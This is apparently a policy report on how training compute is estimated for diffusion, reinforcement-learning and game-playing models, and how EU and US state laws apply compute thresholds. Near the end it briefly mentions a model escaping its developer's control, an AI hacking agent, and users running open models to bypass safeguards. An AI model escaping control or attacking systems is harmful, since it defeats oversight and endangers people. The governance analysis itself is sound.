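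This is probably the source of the figure of one twelfth in a footnote to the Commission's annex. According to the footnote, a model is large enough for the shortcut if it has far more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. By that test, a model with a billion parameters would qualify for any input well short of 12 billion tokens. The test should use the width of the layers instead of the number of parameters.

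The difference matters for video. *Movie Gen* (2024) describes a 30-billion-parameter video generator from Meta in which all tokens attend to one another. Most of its training compute went into a high-resolution stage, where each sample had 73,000 tokens. In a standard transformer with a width of 6,000, attention over that many tokens would take about twice as much computation as everything else, so 6PD would give only about a third of the total. A developer therefore has to count each stage separately, using that stage's sequence length.

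### A language model near 10^23

LLaDA 8B is a transformer that processes text, so 6PD suits it much better. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, report 8.02 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (8.02 × 10^9) × (2.3 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

D includes both hidden and visible tokens because the network processes both, even though training scores it only on the hidden ones. Nie and colleagues estimate that training takes about as much compute as training a conventional language model of the same size on the same amount of data.

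"Large Language Diffusion Models" applies the formula to 6.98 billion of LLaDA's parameters, which gives a total of 9.6 × 10^22, slightly below the 10^23 line. This count leaves out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers and turn the network's results back into tokens. The Commission defines P as all parameters, which puts the model above the line.

Neither version is exact. Looking up a token's numbers takes no arithmetic, but scoring the possible output tokens uses another 0.52 billion parameters. LLaDA has 32 layers with a width of 4,096, and almost all its training sequences are 4,096 tokens long, so attention adds about 1.07 billion multiply-adds per token. With both included, the total is about 1.2 × 10^23. The Commission's shortcut comes close partly by luck, because it omits the attention term but counts a lookup table that requires no arithmetic.

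The hardware method gives a less certain answer. Nie and colleagues used about 130,000 chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. If the H800 matches the H100's peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the Commission's usual assumption of 50 per cent utilisation gives 2.3 × 10^23 operations. The two methods agree only if the chips ran at about 26 per cent utilisation, which is below Epoch AI's typical range.

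*LLaDA-o* (2026) describes another diffusion model, which handles both images and text. Its three training stages took 86,016 chip-hours on H800s and 1,536 on A100s. That comes to about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP at 50 per cent utilisation, or about 9.2 × 10^22 at 30 per cent.

The permitted error of 30 per cent leaves the same ambiguity. A provider could report 9.6 × 10^22 for a model that really took 1.2 × 10^23, and the estimate would be below the threshold but within the permitted error. A regulator can tell which models are far above or below a threshold, but the classification of a model near it may depend on how the provider counts.

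### Other architectures

For a U-Net, a developer has to add up the operations layer by layer, because convolutional layers reuse their parameters across the picture. A layer with 3 × 3 filters, 128 input channels and 128 output channels has about 147,000 parameters (3 × 3 × 128 × 128). Each parameter takes part in two operations per position, so the layer's forward pass takes about 1.2 billion operations on a grid of 64 × 64 positions. An identical layer takes a quarter as many after the U-Net shrinks the grid to 32 × 32.

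Some image generators use several networks in sequence. ADM-U, one of the U-Net systems that Peebles and Xie compare with their own, makes a small picture with one network and enlarges it with a second, which needs almost six times as many operations per pass. If a developer trains such networks separately, the total training compute is the sum of the compute for each run, calculated using that run's own number of pictures.

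A state-space model's computation grows only in proportion to the length of its input. The developer counts the operations that use the parameters and adds those that update the model's fixed-size summary. Epoch AI gives formulas for older recurrent networks, which also process a sequence in order, but it states the usual 2:1 ratio of backward to forward computation only for non-recurrent networks. Developers should therefore check the ratio before multiplying the forward pass's computation by three.

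For mixture-of-experts models such as Nemotron 3 Nano, P should include only the parameters active for each token. If a regulator used all 31.6 billion of Nemotron's parameters, the compute estimate would rise from about 5 × 10^23 to 4.7 × 10^24, and the model would appear to exceed the draft treaty's cap.

Developers who measured utilisation can avoid all these adjustments by using the hardware method. This method is also a useful check on a count from the architecture, since the two are likely to have different errors.

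### The largest image and video models

In mid-2025, Epoch AI reviewed publicly known models and identified 33 that it believed had taken at least 10^25 operations to train. Thirty are language models and three are video generators. It found no image generators, and no models for audio, biology or games.

| Model | Output | Epoch AI's assessment against 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Images | Below 10^23, so more than 100 times under |
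| Movie Gen | Video | Slightly under |
| Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 | Video | Probably over, but speculative |
| Kling and Seedance | Video | Probably under, but could be over |

Image generators can be very good without coming near the threshold. Recraft V3 was near the top of the leaderboards, although Epoch AI considered its developer unlikely to have the resources for a training run of 10^25 operations.

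Video models take much more computation to train. Meta trained Movie Gen on up to 6,144 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips would perform 10^25 operations in about seven weeks, which is feasible for a large company.

The evidence that any video generator has exceeded 10^25 FLOP is indirect. Epoch AI couldn't calculate the compute behind Sora and the Veo models because OpenAI and Google DeepMind hadn't published enough about them. Instead, it noted that people preferred the output of Sora and Veo 2 to that of Meta's Movie Gen, and that both companies had more computing power than Meta had used. But better algorithms or data could also explain the preference. When Epoch AI tested a similar method on language models with known compute, using benchmark scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It couldn't use this method for video because there were no standard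 benchmarks.

Since Movie Gen was only slightly below the threshold, Sora wouldn't have needed much more compute to exceed it. But in a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI put the training compute of a later version, Sora Turbo, between 10^24 and 10^26, with a 10 per cent chance that it was lower and the same chance that it was higher. OpenAI could narrow that range considerably using its own training records.

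## Counting the training compute of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, unlike diffusion, the model generates its own training material, so the training compute total depends on what a regulator counts. Counting only the operations that change the model's parameters can give a far smaller figure than counting all the operations the chips performed.

### Operations per token

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to solve mathematics problems. In their standard setup, the model generated 16 answers to each of 48 problems before every update, with up to 14,000 tokens per answer. A program checked the final answers and scored each one +1 or −1. The average score of each problem's 16 answers was the baseline for the update.

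A model with P active parameters takes about 2P operations to generate a token and about 6P to train on it. If the developer trains on every generated token, the total is about 8P per token. If the developer keeps only one rollout in ten, the model generates about ten tokens for each one used in training, and the total per trained token rises to about 10 × 2P + 6P = 26P.

Over a thousand updates in the standard setup, the model generated at most 768 × 14,000 × 1,000 tokens, or about 11 billion. At 8P FLOP per token, the total is 6.9 × 10^20 FLOP. This estimate leaves out attention, which matters more for long answers. In a transformer with a width of 4,096, attention over 14,000 tokens would add more than a quarter to the estimate.

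Developers discard some rollouts that the model can learn nothing from. If all 16 answers to a problem are correct, every score equals the average and the update is zero, so Khatri and colleagues drop that problem from the batch. A model with a 95 per cent chance of solving a problem has about a 44 per cent chance of getting all 16 answers right. A method called DAPO also replaces the dropped problems, generating answers to new ones until the batch is full again. The number of discarded tokens therefore depends on how hard the problems are for the model, which changes as it learns.

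The compute needed to score an answer depends on the method. Comparing a number with the correct answer takes almost none. A reward model, a second network that predicts how good an answer is, needs a forward pass over the whole answer, which takes about two operations per token for each of its own parameters. Some scoring models generate text before giving a score, which takes more compute.

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × 10^24 operations by the 6PD formula. The developer then trains the model on 2 trillion tokens of its own answers, scored by an automatic check that uses little compute.

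| What counts | RL compute (FLOP) | Total with pre-training (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Updates only (6P) | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Updates and rollouts, all rollouts kept (8P) | 1.6 × 10^24 | 7.6 × 10^24 |
| Updates and rollouts, one in ten kept (26P) | 5.2 × 10^24 | 1.12 × 10^25 |

In the last case the model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 only because of rollouts that the developer threw away. The gap between the bottom row and the other two is also larger than the 30 per cent error that the Commission permits.

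The hardware method has its own difficulty with reinforcement learning, because chips work much less efficiently when they generate text than when they train on it. Khatri and colleagues used 80 chips for a typical run and assigned 64 of them to writing answers and 16 to updating the model. Generation thus occupied 80 per cent of the chips, although it accounts for only a quarter of the operations if the developer keeps every rollout. For the two groups to keep pace, each training chip would have to perform about 12 times as many useful operations per second as each generating chip. (The ratio would be lower if many rollouts were dropped.)

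When Epoch AI converts operations into costs, it assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning. A developer who applied the 50 per cent utilisation from the Commission's worked examples to a reinforcement learning run would overstate its compute by a factor of 2.5 to 10. It would be more accurate to apply the formula separately to the generating chips and the training chips, with a measured utilisation for each.

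### What the EU rules count

The European Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts cumulative compute, generally meaning all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. For models without systemic risk, it counts only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates". The annex to its guidelines gives examples of what providers should include in the cumulative total and what they may leave out.

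| Activity | Cumulative total |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Include |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Include |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Include |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | May leave out |
| Training reward models and value functions | May leave out |
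| Training the parent model in distillation | May leave out |
| Evaluations and safety tests that are purely diagnostic | May leave out |
| Experiments that help only through what researchers learn from them | May leave out |

(A value function is a network that predicts how well an attempt will turn out. In distillation, a developer trains one model to reproduce the behaviour of another, called the parent.)

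The annex settles some of the cases that critics of thresholds have raised. Hooker asked about a developer who trains several models separately and merges them, and the Commission adds up the compute used for all of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan asked about failed techniques, and a provider may leave out the compute spent on these if the only benefit was what its staff learned. This exemption covers a lot of computation, since AI developers spend most of their research and development compute budget on something other than the final run (Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

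Reinforcement learning rollouts don't appear in the annex, but the rule on synthetic data seems to cover them, since a rollout is text that the model generates and the developer trains on, normally without publishing it. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100, because it couldn't have found the best 10 without the rest. By the same reasoning, a developer who keeps one rollout in ten would have to count 26P per trained token. Even if a provider argued that rollouts aren't synthetic data, the general rule would probably still include them, because the model wouldn't have improved without them.

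It is less clear whether the developer must count the computation used for scoring. The Commission exempts the computation used to train reward models but doesn't discuss the computation used to run them. The general rule suggests including it, since the scores shape every update. Distillation raises a similar issue. The developer may leave out the computation used to train the parent model, but has to count any computation used to generate private training data for the new model with the parent.

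The exemption for public data may also leave a gap. The Commission exempts this data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. But the exemption covers all publicly accessible synthetic data, so a developer who published its rollouts could argue that it no longer had to count the compute used to generate them.

The narrower definition applies to the Commission's lower threshold of 10^23 for general-purpose models. On a literal reading, only the 6P for updates contributes directly, so generation isn't counted. A provider could reasonably count the generation of rollouts it keeps, since each update is calculated from them, but hardly that of rollouts it discards. A single model can therefore have two legitimate totals, a smaller one for the 10^23 threshold and a larger one for the 10^25 threshold.

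Reinforcement learning after release counts too. The Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of one model's life, and expects a provider that starts below 10^25 to track its cumulative compute. A company that repeatedly improves a released model with reinforcement learning may therefore cross the threshold without a new pre-training run. A provider also has to make its first estimate before pre-training begins, when it can't know how many rollouts it will discard.

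### AlphaGo Zero

The treatment of rollouts matters most when generating them takes far more work than learning from them. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, is an extreme example. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained a convolutional network that looks at a board position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win. To choose a move in training, the program ran 1,600 simulations. In each one it followed a line of promising moves until it reached a position it hadn't examined, and had the network evaluate that position. It then played one of the moves it had explored most. (The authors say that the program uses no "rollouts", but they mean the fast simulated games that earlier Go programs played to evaluate a position. In the sense used for language models, each complete game is a rollout.)

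Silver and colleagues then trained the network to predict the winner of the game and the move the search selected. Generating one position took up to 1,600 forward passes, while training on it took about as much computation as three forward passes.

The larger of their two runs lasted 40 days. The program played 29 million games against itself, and the developers updated the network on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. Assuming 200 moves per game, the two parts come to:

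Self-play: 29 million × 200 × 1,600 ≈ 9.3 × 10^12 forward passes

Updates: 3.1 million × 2,048 × 3 ≈ 1.9 × 10^10 forward passes

Self-play therefore took nearly 500 times as many operations as the updates. The ratio would be about 240 with games of 100 moves and about 730 with games of 300 moves. These figures may be a little high, because the program reused part of each search for the next move and stored positions that it could reach by different routes.

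The network's dimensions allow an estimate in FLOP. Almost all its computation is in 78 layers of 3 × 3 filters, with 256 channels in and out, on a board of 19 × 19 points. One forward pass therefore takes about 2 × (3 × 3 × 256 × 256) × 361 × 78, or 3.3 × 10^10 FLOP, which puts self-play at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP and the updates at 6.3 × 10^20. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would require approval at 10^22 FLOP, which is well below the self-play figure but well above the figure for the updates. The EU's thresholds for general-purpose models wouldn't apply to a program that can only play Go, but a language model that learned through a similar search would raise the same problem.

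AlphaGo Zero also shows that evaluation can be part of training. After every 1,000 updates, the program tested the new network in 400 games against the best one so far, and the new network took over self-play if it won more than 55 per cent of them. On that schedule, the 40-day run would have included 1.24 million test games, or about 4 per cent on top of the self-play games. These tests weren't purely diagnostic, because their results decided which network generated the training data. A provider of a language model probably couldn't leave similar tests out of its compute count under the EU's exemption.

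DeepMind divided its hardware for AlphaZero just as unevenly. It used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to generate games and 64 second-generation chips to train the networks, according to the Chess Programming Wiki.

Language models could learn in a similar way. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, describes a loop in which a model reasons at length about a problem, the developer trains it to give the same answer without the reasoning, and the improved model then reasons about harder problems. Ord doesn't know whether the loop would work, since progress might stop early or each round might take too long. If it did, most of the training compute could again go into generation. (Ord's account of AlphaGo Zero gives 4.9 million games for the 40-day run, but that figure is for the three-day run.)

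### The share of RL in leading language models

How much this matters for today's language models depends on how much of their training is reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained without human-written examples of reasoning, took 100,000 H800 chip-hours, equal to 3.75 per cent of the model's pre-training compute.

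That percentage appears to be a share of chip-hours, which overstates reinforcement learning's share of the operations. At the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, utilisation is 12.5 per cent for reinforcement learning and 25 per cent for pre-training, so 3.75 per cent of the chip-hours would be about 1.9 per cent of the operations. Across the full ranges, the share of operations could be from 0.5 to 5 per cent. With a share that small, even a threefold disagreement about rollouts would change the total by less than the Commission's permitted error.

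The share has probably risen a good deal since. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok-3 to Grok-4. The companies haven't disclosed the underlying amounts, so these multiples show fast growth but not the resulting share. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that AI companies are focusing intensely on scaling up reinforcement learning.

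Cursor, a maker of programming tools, has disclosed that reinforcement learning took more compute than pre-training the base model for its Composer 1.5, according to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) by the consultancy Digital Applied. Digital Applied concludes that this is now true of frontier laboratories in general, but one company's coding model is weak evidence for that. In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI says there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that developers have probably become much more efficient at it since o1 and o3. More efficient methods could slow the growth in compute, or they could make it worthwhile to use more compute.

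The experiments by Khatri and colleagues give reasons to expect both limits and further growth. As they added compute, the performance of each training recipe approached a ceiling, near which more of the same training would achieve little. But they could raise the ceiling by letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000, or by using a larger model. Both changes increase the compute needed for each rollout.

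### Compute at the time of use

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to use more computation after training, when they answer questions. The EU's cumulative total doesn't include that computation. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares the EU threshold, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging, non-statutory approach, and finds that none of them attaches obligations to computation used after training.

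AlphaGo Zero shows how much it can matter to leave out the compute used for search during play. Without search, its fully trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. With five seconds of search per move, the same network reached 5,185. Search took it from roughly professional level to far stronger than any human, with no change in training compute.

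For language models, Ord uses a rule of thumb based on research into the trade-off between training and use:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of compute at use

Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, uses 10,000 times the normal computation per question. That is four orders of magnitude more, so the model would gain 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 orders of magnitude in equivalent training compute. It would perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, which would be far above the threshold. The factor of 0.7 is uncertain, and estimates from 0.5 to 1 would put the equivalent training compute anywhere between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP.

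The rule also doesn't hold for every task or at every scale. Extra computation helps most where a model can check its answer, as in mathematics and programming, or where the task has many steps. Many methods reach a point where more computation adds nothing, and Ord doubts that a model of GPT-4's generation could make good use of 100,000 times the normal amount. But that point is rising. OpenAI demonstrated o3 using 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the smallest of its reasoning models. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with making models better at using extra computation, so a fairly small increase in training compute may allow a model to use much more computation when it runs.

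Cost provides some protection, because whoever runs the model pays for the extra computation on every question, but it is less of a deterrent to someone with a single important task. The same paper gives the example of an AI hacking agent that scans many databases and tries many ways of breaking in. A malicious user could run an openly available model for longer instead of trying to bypass the safeguards on a leading company's model. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI also points out that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, so an attack that is too expensive one year may be affordable soon after.

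Adding this computation to the training total would create a different sort of rule, because a developer can report a model's training compute once, while the compute at the time of use varies from question to question. A developer that publishes its model may never learn how much compute others use to run it. Ord suggests a compromise in which the law would cover any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and also any model above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, whose developer had trained it to benefit from long reasoning. He concedes that this would be more complicated and leave fewer clear boundaries, since a regulator would have to decide what kind of training a developer had done as well as how much.

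## Which models the laws cover

AlphaGo Zero is outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models even though its self-play used more compute than the lower threshold. A model's compute matters only if the law regulates that kind of model, and for systems that don't produce language, the kind of model usually determines whether the law applies.

### The EU test for a general-purpose model

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition includes no compute figure and doesn't mention architecture. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before bringing them to market.

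A developer can't easily tell from this wording whether a particular model qualifies, and the European Commission considered it unfeasible to list every ability that would count. Its 2025 guidelines therefore contain a simpler test. A model is normally general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

1. Its training took more than 10^23 FLOP.
2. It can generate language, or it can turn text into images or video.

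Language here covers speech and computer code as well as ordinary text.

The first condition is based on a recital of the Act, under which models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. To convert that into operations, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models of roughly that size and got results from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. Seven of the eight generate language. The other is the image diffusion model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train, so the lower EU threshold takes some account of diffusion models.

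The Commission based the second condition on what different outputs allow a model to do. Models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in the Commission's view no other type of output gives a model so many abilities. Image and video generators can usually do less, but the Commission includes them because they can depict many different things, which makes them useful for many distinct tasks.

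Neither condition depends on the architecture or the training objective. A language model that fills in blanks has to meet the same two conditions as one that predicts the next word.

The conditions are only indicative, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A model that meets both is still not general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can handle only a narrow set of tasks. A model that fails one of them is general-purpose if it competently handles a wide range. The Commission gives several examples of models that would be out of scope even though their developers had used 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold:

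- A model that only plays chess or video games generates no language and turns no text into pictures, so it fails the second condition. The same goes for a model of weather patterns or other physical systems.
- A model that transcribes speech, or reads text aloud, does generate language. But it does only that one job.
- A model that composes music from a text prompt generates speech when it sings the lyrics. The Commission still considers its range of tasks too narrow.
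- A model that increases the resolution of images, or fills in their damaged or missing parts, is too narrow as well.

Diffusion models are often used to enlarge and repair pictures. Two diffusion models with the same network and training compute can therefore differ in legal status, depending on whether the developer trained them to generate images from descriptions or to repair photographs.

The Commission treats the picture-repair models in its examples as meeting the second condition because they generate images. This is slightly odd, since the condition refers to turning text into images and an upscaler may take no text at all. The inconsistency doesn't change the result here, but it could matter for a model that animates a still photograph without a text prompt. Such a model would meet the condition if generating video were enough, but not if the input had to be text.

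Some well-known image generators also fall outside the laws because they used too little training compute. Epoch AI estimated that Stable Diffusion 3 was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, so its provider could presume that it isn't a general-purpose model, even though it turns text into images.

A provider whose model qualifies must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence and doesn't charge for it, the European Commission requires only the copyright policy and the summary. The duties apply to any company that supplies the model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Commission also counts some internal use as supply, such as running the model in a process essential to a service for customers.

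The Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Presumption and designation

The heavier EU duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. A chess program trained with 10^26 FLOP would not be subject to them, because the 10^25 FLOP threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk only for general-purpose models.

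A text-to-video model can be general-purpose, so the presumption could apply to Sora, which Epoch AI thinks probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI could then try to rebut it by arguing to the European Commission that Sora lacks high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". It would have to supply evidence, including actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, training techniques, and kinds of input and output, so a provider can make an unusual design part of its case.

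In such an argument, the provider can't rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add, because the Commission regards the underlying risk as still present. The Commission will also consider how far the model is above 10^25. The duties still apply after the provider submits the argument, and end if the Commission accepts it. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

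The best video generator would match "the most advanced models" if the Commission compared it only with other video generators, but it might fall well short of the leading language models. The definition doesn't specify which comparison applies, but it refers to the most advanced models in general, which seems to favour comparing all kinds together. On that reading, a provider of a video generator would have a good chance of rebutting the presumption. The Commission also expects the standard to rise as models improve.

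The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. The Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider. After six months the provider may ask for a reassessment, but must give new and detailed reasons.

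It is unclear whether the Commission has ever designated a model this way. It has had the power to do so since August 2025, and Article 52(6) of the Act requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. No official designation decision appears to be public as of early October 2026.

The Commission can designate a model that doesn't meet the compute requirement, but the model must still be general-purpose. It could designate an unexpectedly capable small language model, including a diffusion model or one that relies on long reasoning when used. It couldn't designate a dangerous model that does only one kind of task unless it first concluded that the model was general-purpose.

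### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws with a threshold of 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 came first. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), regulates "frontier models". A frontier model is a "foundation model" whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and a foundation model must be all of the following:

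- "trained on a broad data set"
- "designed for generality of output"
- "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks"

These words exclude narrow systems. An agent that has learned only from its own games of Go has no broad data set and wasn't designed for general output. A speech transcriber trained on very varied recordings would meet the data requirement, but it wasn't designed for general output either. The statute doesn't define "broad" or "generality", and it has no list of examples like the Commission's.

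California's definition of a frontier model is not restricted to language models. Developers must state which types of output their frontier models support, so the legislature evidently expected more than text. The European Commission has decided that text-to-video models can qualify under EU law, but a Californian developer has to work out from the definition's three requirements whether such a model is covered.

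The Californian test also depends partly on what the developer intended, while the EU's depends on what the model can do. Suppose a developer builds a system to control laboratory equipment and later finds that it can also write software and plan experiments in unrelated fields. These abilities could make the system general-purpose under EU law, but in California the developer could argue that it never designed the system for generality.

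New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The governor signed it in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same three-part definition of a foundation model and the same threshold. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

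The original version had no such restriction. It covered any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A game-playing agent or a genome model of that size would have qualified. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost condition would have been slightly harder to meet than the compute threshold.

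The original version also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the amendment removed this provision too. A distilled model now counts as a frontier model in New York only if it meets the ordinary definition.

Illinois passed the third law, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its duties begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common approach emerging across the three states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines foundation models and frontier models as California's law does. Illinois adds a requirement that large developers undergo a yearly independent audit.

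All three states count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't avoid the laws by training with whole numbers, a possibility Heim and Koessler had raised. The total also includes "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The statutes don't specify which parts of reinforcement learning count. A natural reading includes rollouts, the answers a model generates during training, because generating them is part of the method. But the statutes have no equivalent of the Commission's rule on discarded samples.

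In these states the duties also depend on the size of the company. In California, every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. California's statute has no procedure for exempting a harmless foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or for adding a dangerous one trained with fewer.

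### Six cases

The table shows how EU and Californian law would apply to six kinds of system, with the deciding consideration listed first in each case. These results are interpretations of the legal wording, not official rulings.

| System | EU law | Californian law |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video diffusion model | Size. The Commission names text-to-video, so both EU thresholds can apply. | Size at present. The definition probably fits, but no video generator is known to exceed 10^26. |
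| Diffusion language model | Size. LLaDA 8B, at about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, is close to the lower threshold. | Size. LLaDA 8B is about 800 times below the threshold. |
| Game-playing agent | Definition. An agent that only plays games is outside at any size. | Definition. It isn't designed for general output. |
| Genome model | Definition, probably. Its output is DNA, not language in the ordinary sense. | Definition in principle, size in practice. |
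| Robot-control model | Definition. It depends on whether the model also generates language and how many tasks it can do. | Definition. It depends on the breadth of the data, design and tasks. |
| Language model with heavy RL | Size. Private rollouts normally count towards 10^25. | Size. Reinforcement learning counts towards 10^26. |

#### Genome models

The Commission's guidelines probably do not cover genome models, though they contain no biological example to confirm this. The Commission singled out language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and a DNA sequence serves none of these purposes in the way a sentence does. The weather example also suggests that the Commission would treat predicting the effects of mutations and designing new sequences as tasks within a single field. The argument for coverage is that a genome model literally generates text, since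 it learns to predict the letters of DNA much as a language model learns to predict words, and can write new sequences.

California's law is more open to interpretation. A developer could train a model on genomes from thousands of species and design it for many biological tasks. Its data might count as "broad" and its output as general when compared with other biological tools, but not when compared with a chatbot. Nobody has needed to decide so far. The protein model xTrimoPGLM took about 6 × 10^23 operations, less than 1/150 of California's threshold. A model trained on both DNA and a wide range of English text would be much easier to classify as a foundation model, and it would also meet the EU test.

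#### Robot-control models

Some developers build robot-control models by taking a language model that can also process images and training it to output movements. If the resulting model can still answer questions in text, it meets the EU's second condition, but it must also be able to do a wide range of things competently. If it outputs only movements, it fails the second condition but could still be covered as an exception. A model that can only make a robot stack boxes is plainly narrow, but a model becomes harder to exclude as its developer adds tasks such as cooking, cleaning and assembling furniture on request.

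Often the robotics company will have started from someone else's language model. In the EU, it becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if it changes the original significantly. The European Commission normally takes this to mean using more than a third of the compute used for the original training. If the original was trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the further training would have to exceed 10^24 FLOP. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below this threshold. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

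#### Reinforcement learning by another company

The same limit affects language models trained heavily with reinforcement learning. A company that trained another company's general-purpose model as heavily as Cursor trained Composer 1.5 would easily exceed a third of the model's original training compute and count as a provider under EU law.

Under California's definitions, a frontier model may have no "frontier developer" if two companies train it in stages. Suppose one company trains a foundation model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and a second company then uses another 5 × 10^25 to train it further with reinforcement learning. The total is 1.3 × 10^26, above the 10^26 threshold, so the finished model is a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold, and each company used less than that.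 On this reading neither company would have any duties, although a court might attribute the first company's computation to the second.

New York uses the same wording. Illinois defines a frontier developer more briefly, as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". That definition might cover the second company more easily. In the EU, the second company would be a provider with systemic-risk duties because it used more than a third of the original compute to modify a model that was already above 10^25 FLOP.

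The wording of "frontier developer" is presumably meant to protect small companies. Without it, anyone who made a minor change to a published frontier model might have become responsible for a new one.

### Whether narrow systems should stay outside

One reason to leave narrow systems out is the cost of compliance. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^23 operations cost only about $70,000, so a compute threshold at that level with no further test could cover many companies and research groups with no interest in general-purpose AI. A weather service, for example, would have to document its model for other developers and write a copyright policy, neither of which would make its forecasts safer. The Commission says it wanted simple conditions because so many organisations have to check whether the rules apply to them.

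This argument is much weaker at 10^26 operations, because a developer who can pay for a training run that large can also afford to publish a report. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but the compute threshold and the revenue test already spare most of them, so the generality requirement adds little protection.

A better reason at that scale is that the American laws address particular dangers. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The model must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A weather model or a chess program is very unlikely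 to do any of this, however much compute it takes to train.

Other rules can deal with the harms that narrow systems cause. The AI Act has separate requirements for AI systems, and many of these requirements depend on what people use the systems for. Laws on machinery and medical devices also apply to products that contain AI. A robot arm that injures a factory worker is a familiar kind of safety problem. The Dutch tax authority's fraud program harmed people through the way officials used it, so a rule about its use would have been far more relevant than one about its training.

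The case against the exclusion is strongest for biology. Expert help with a biological weapon is the first type of harm in California's definition, and a specialised model might provide that help without being at all general. Its developer would have no duty under SB 53 to assess the danger or report an incident. Product rules might not help, because they mostly concern a product's intended use, and somebody designing a pathogen would be misusing the model. California's legislature warned that less advanced models might in future pose catastrophic risks and require new laws, but it was referring only to foundation models.

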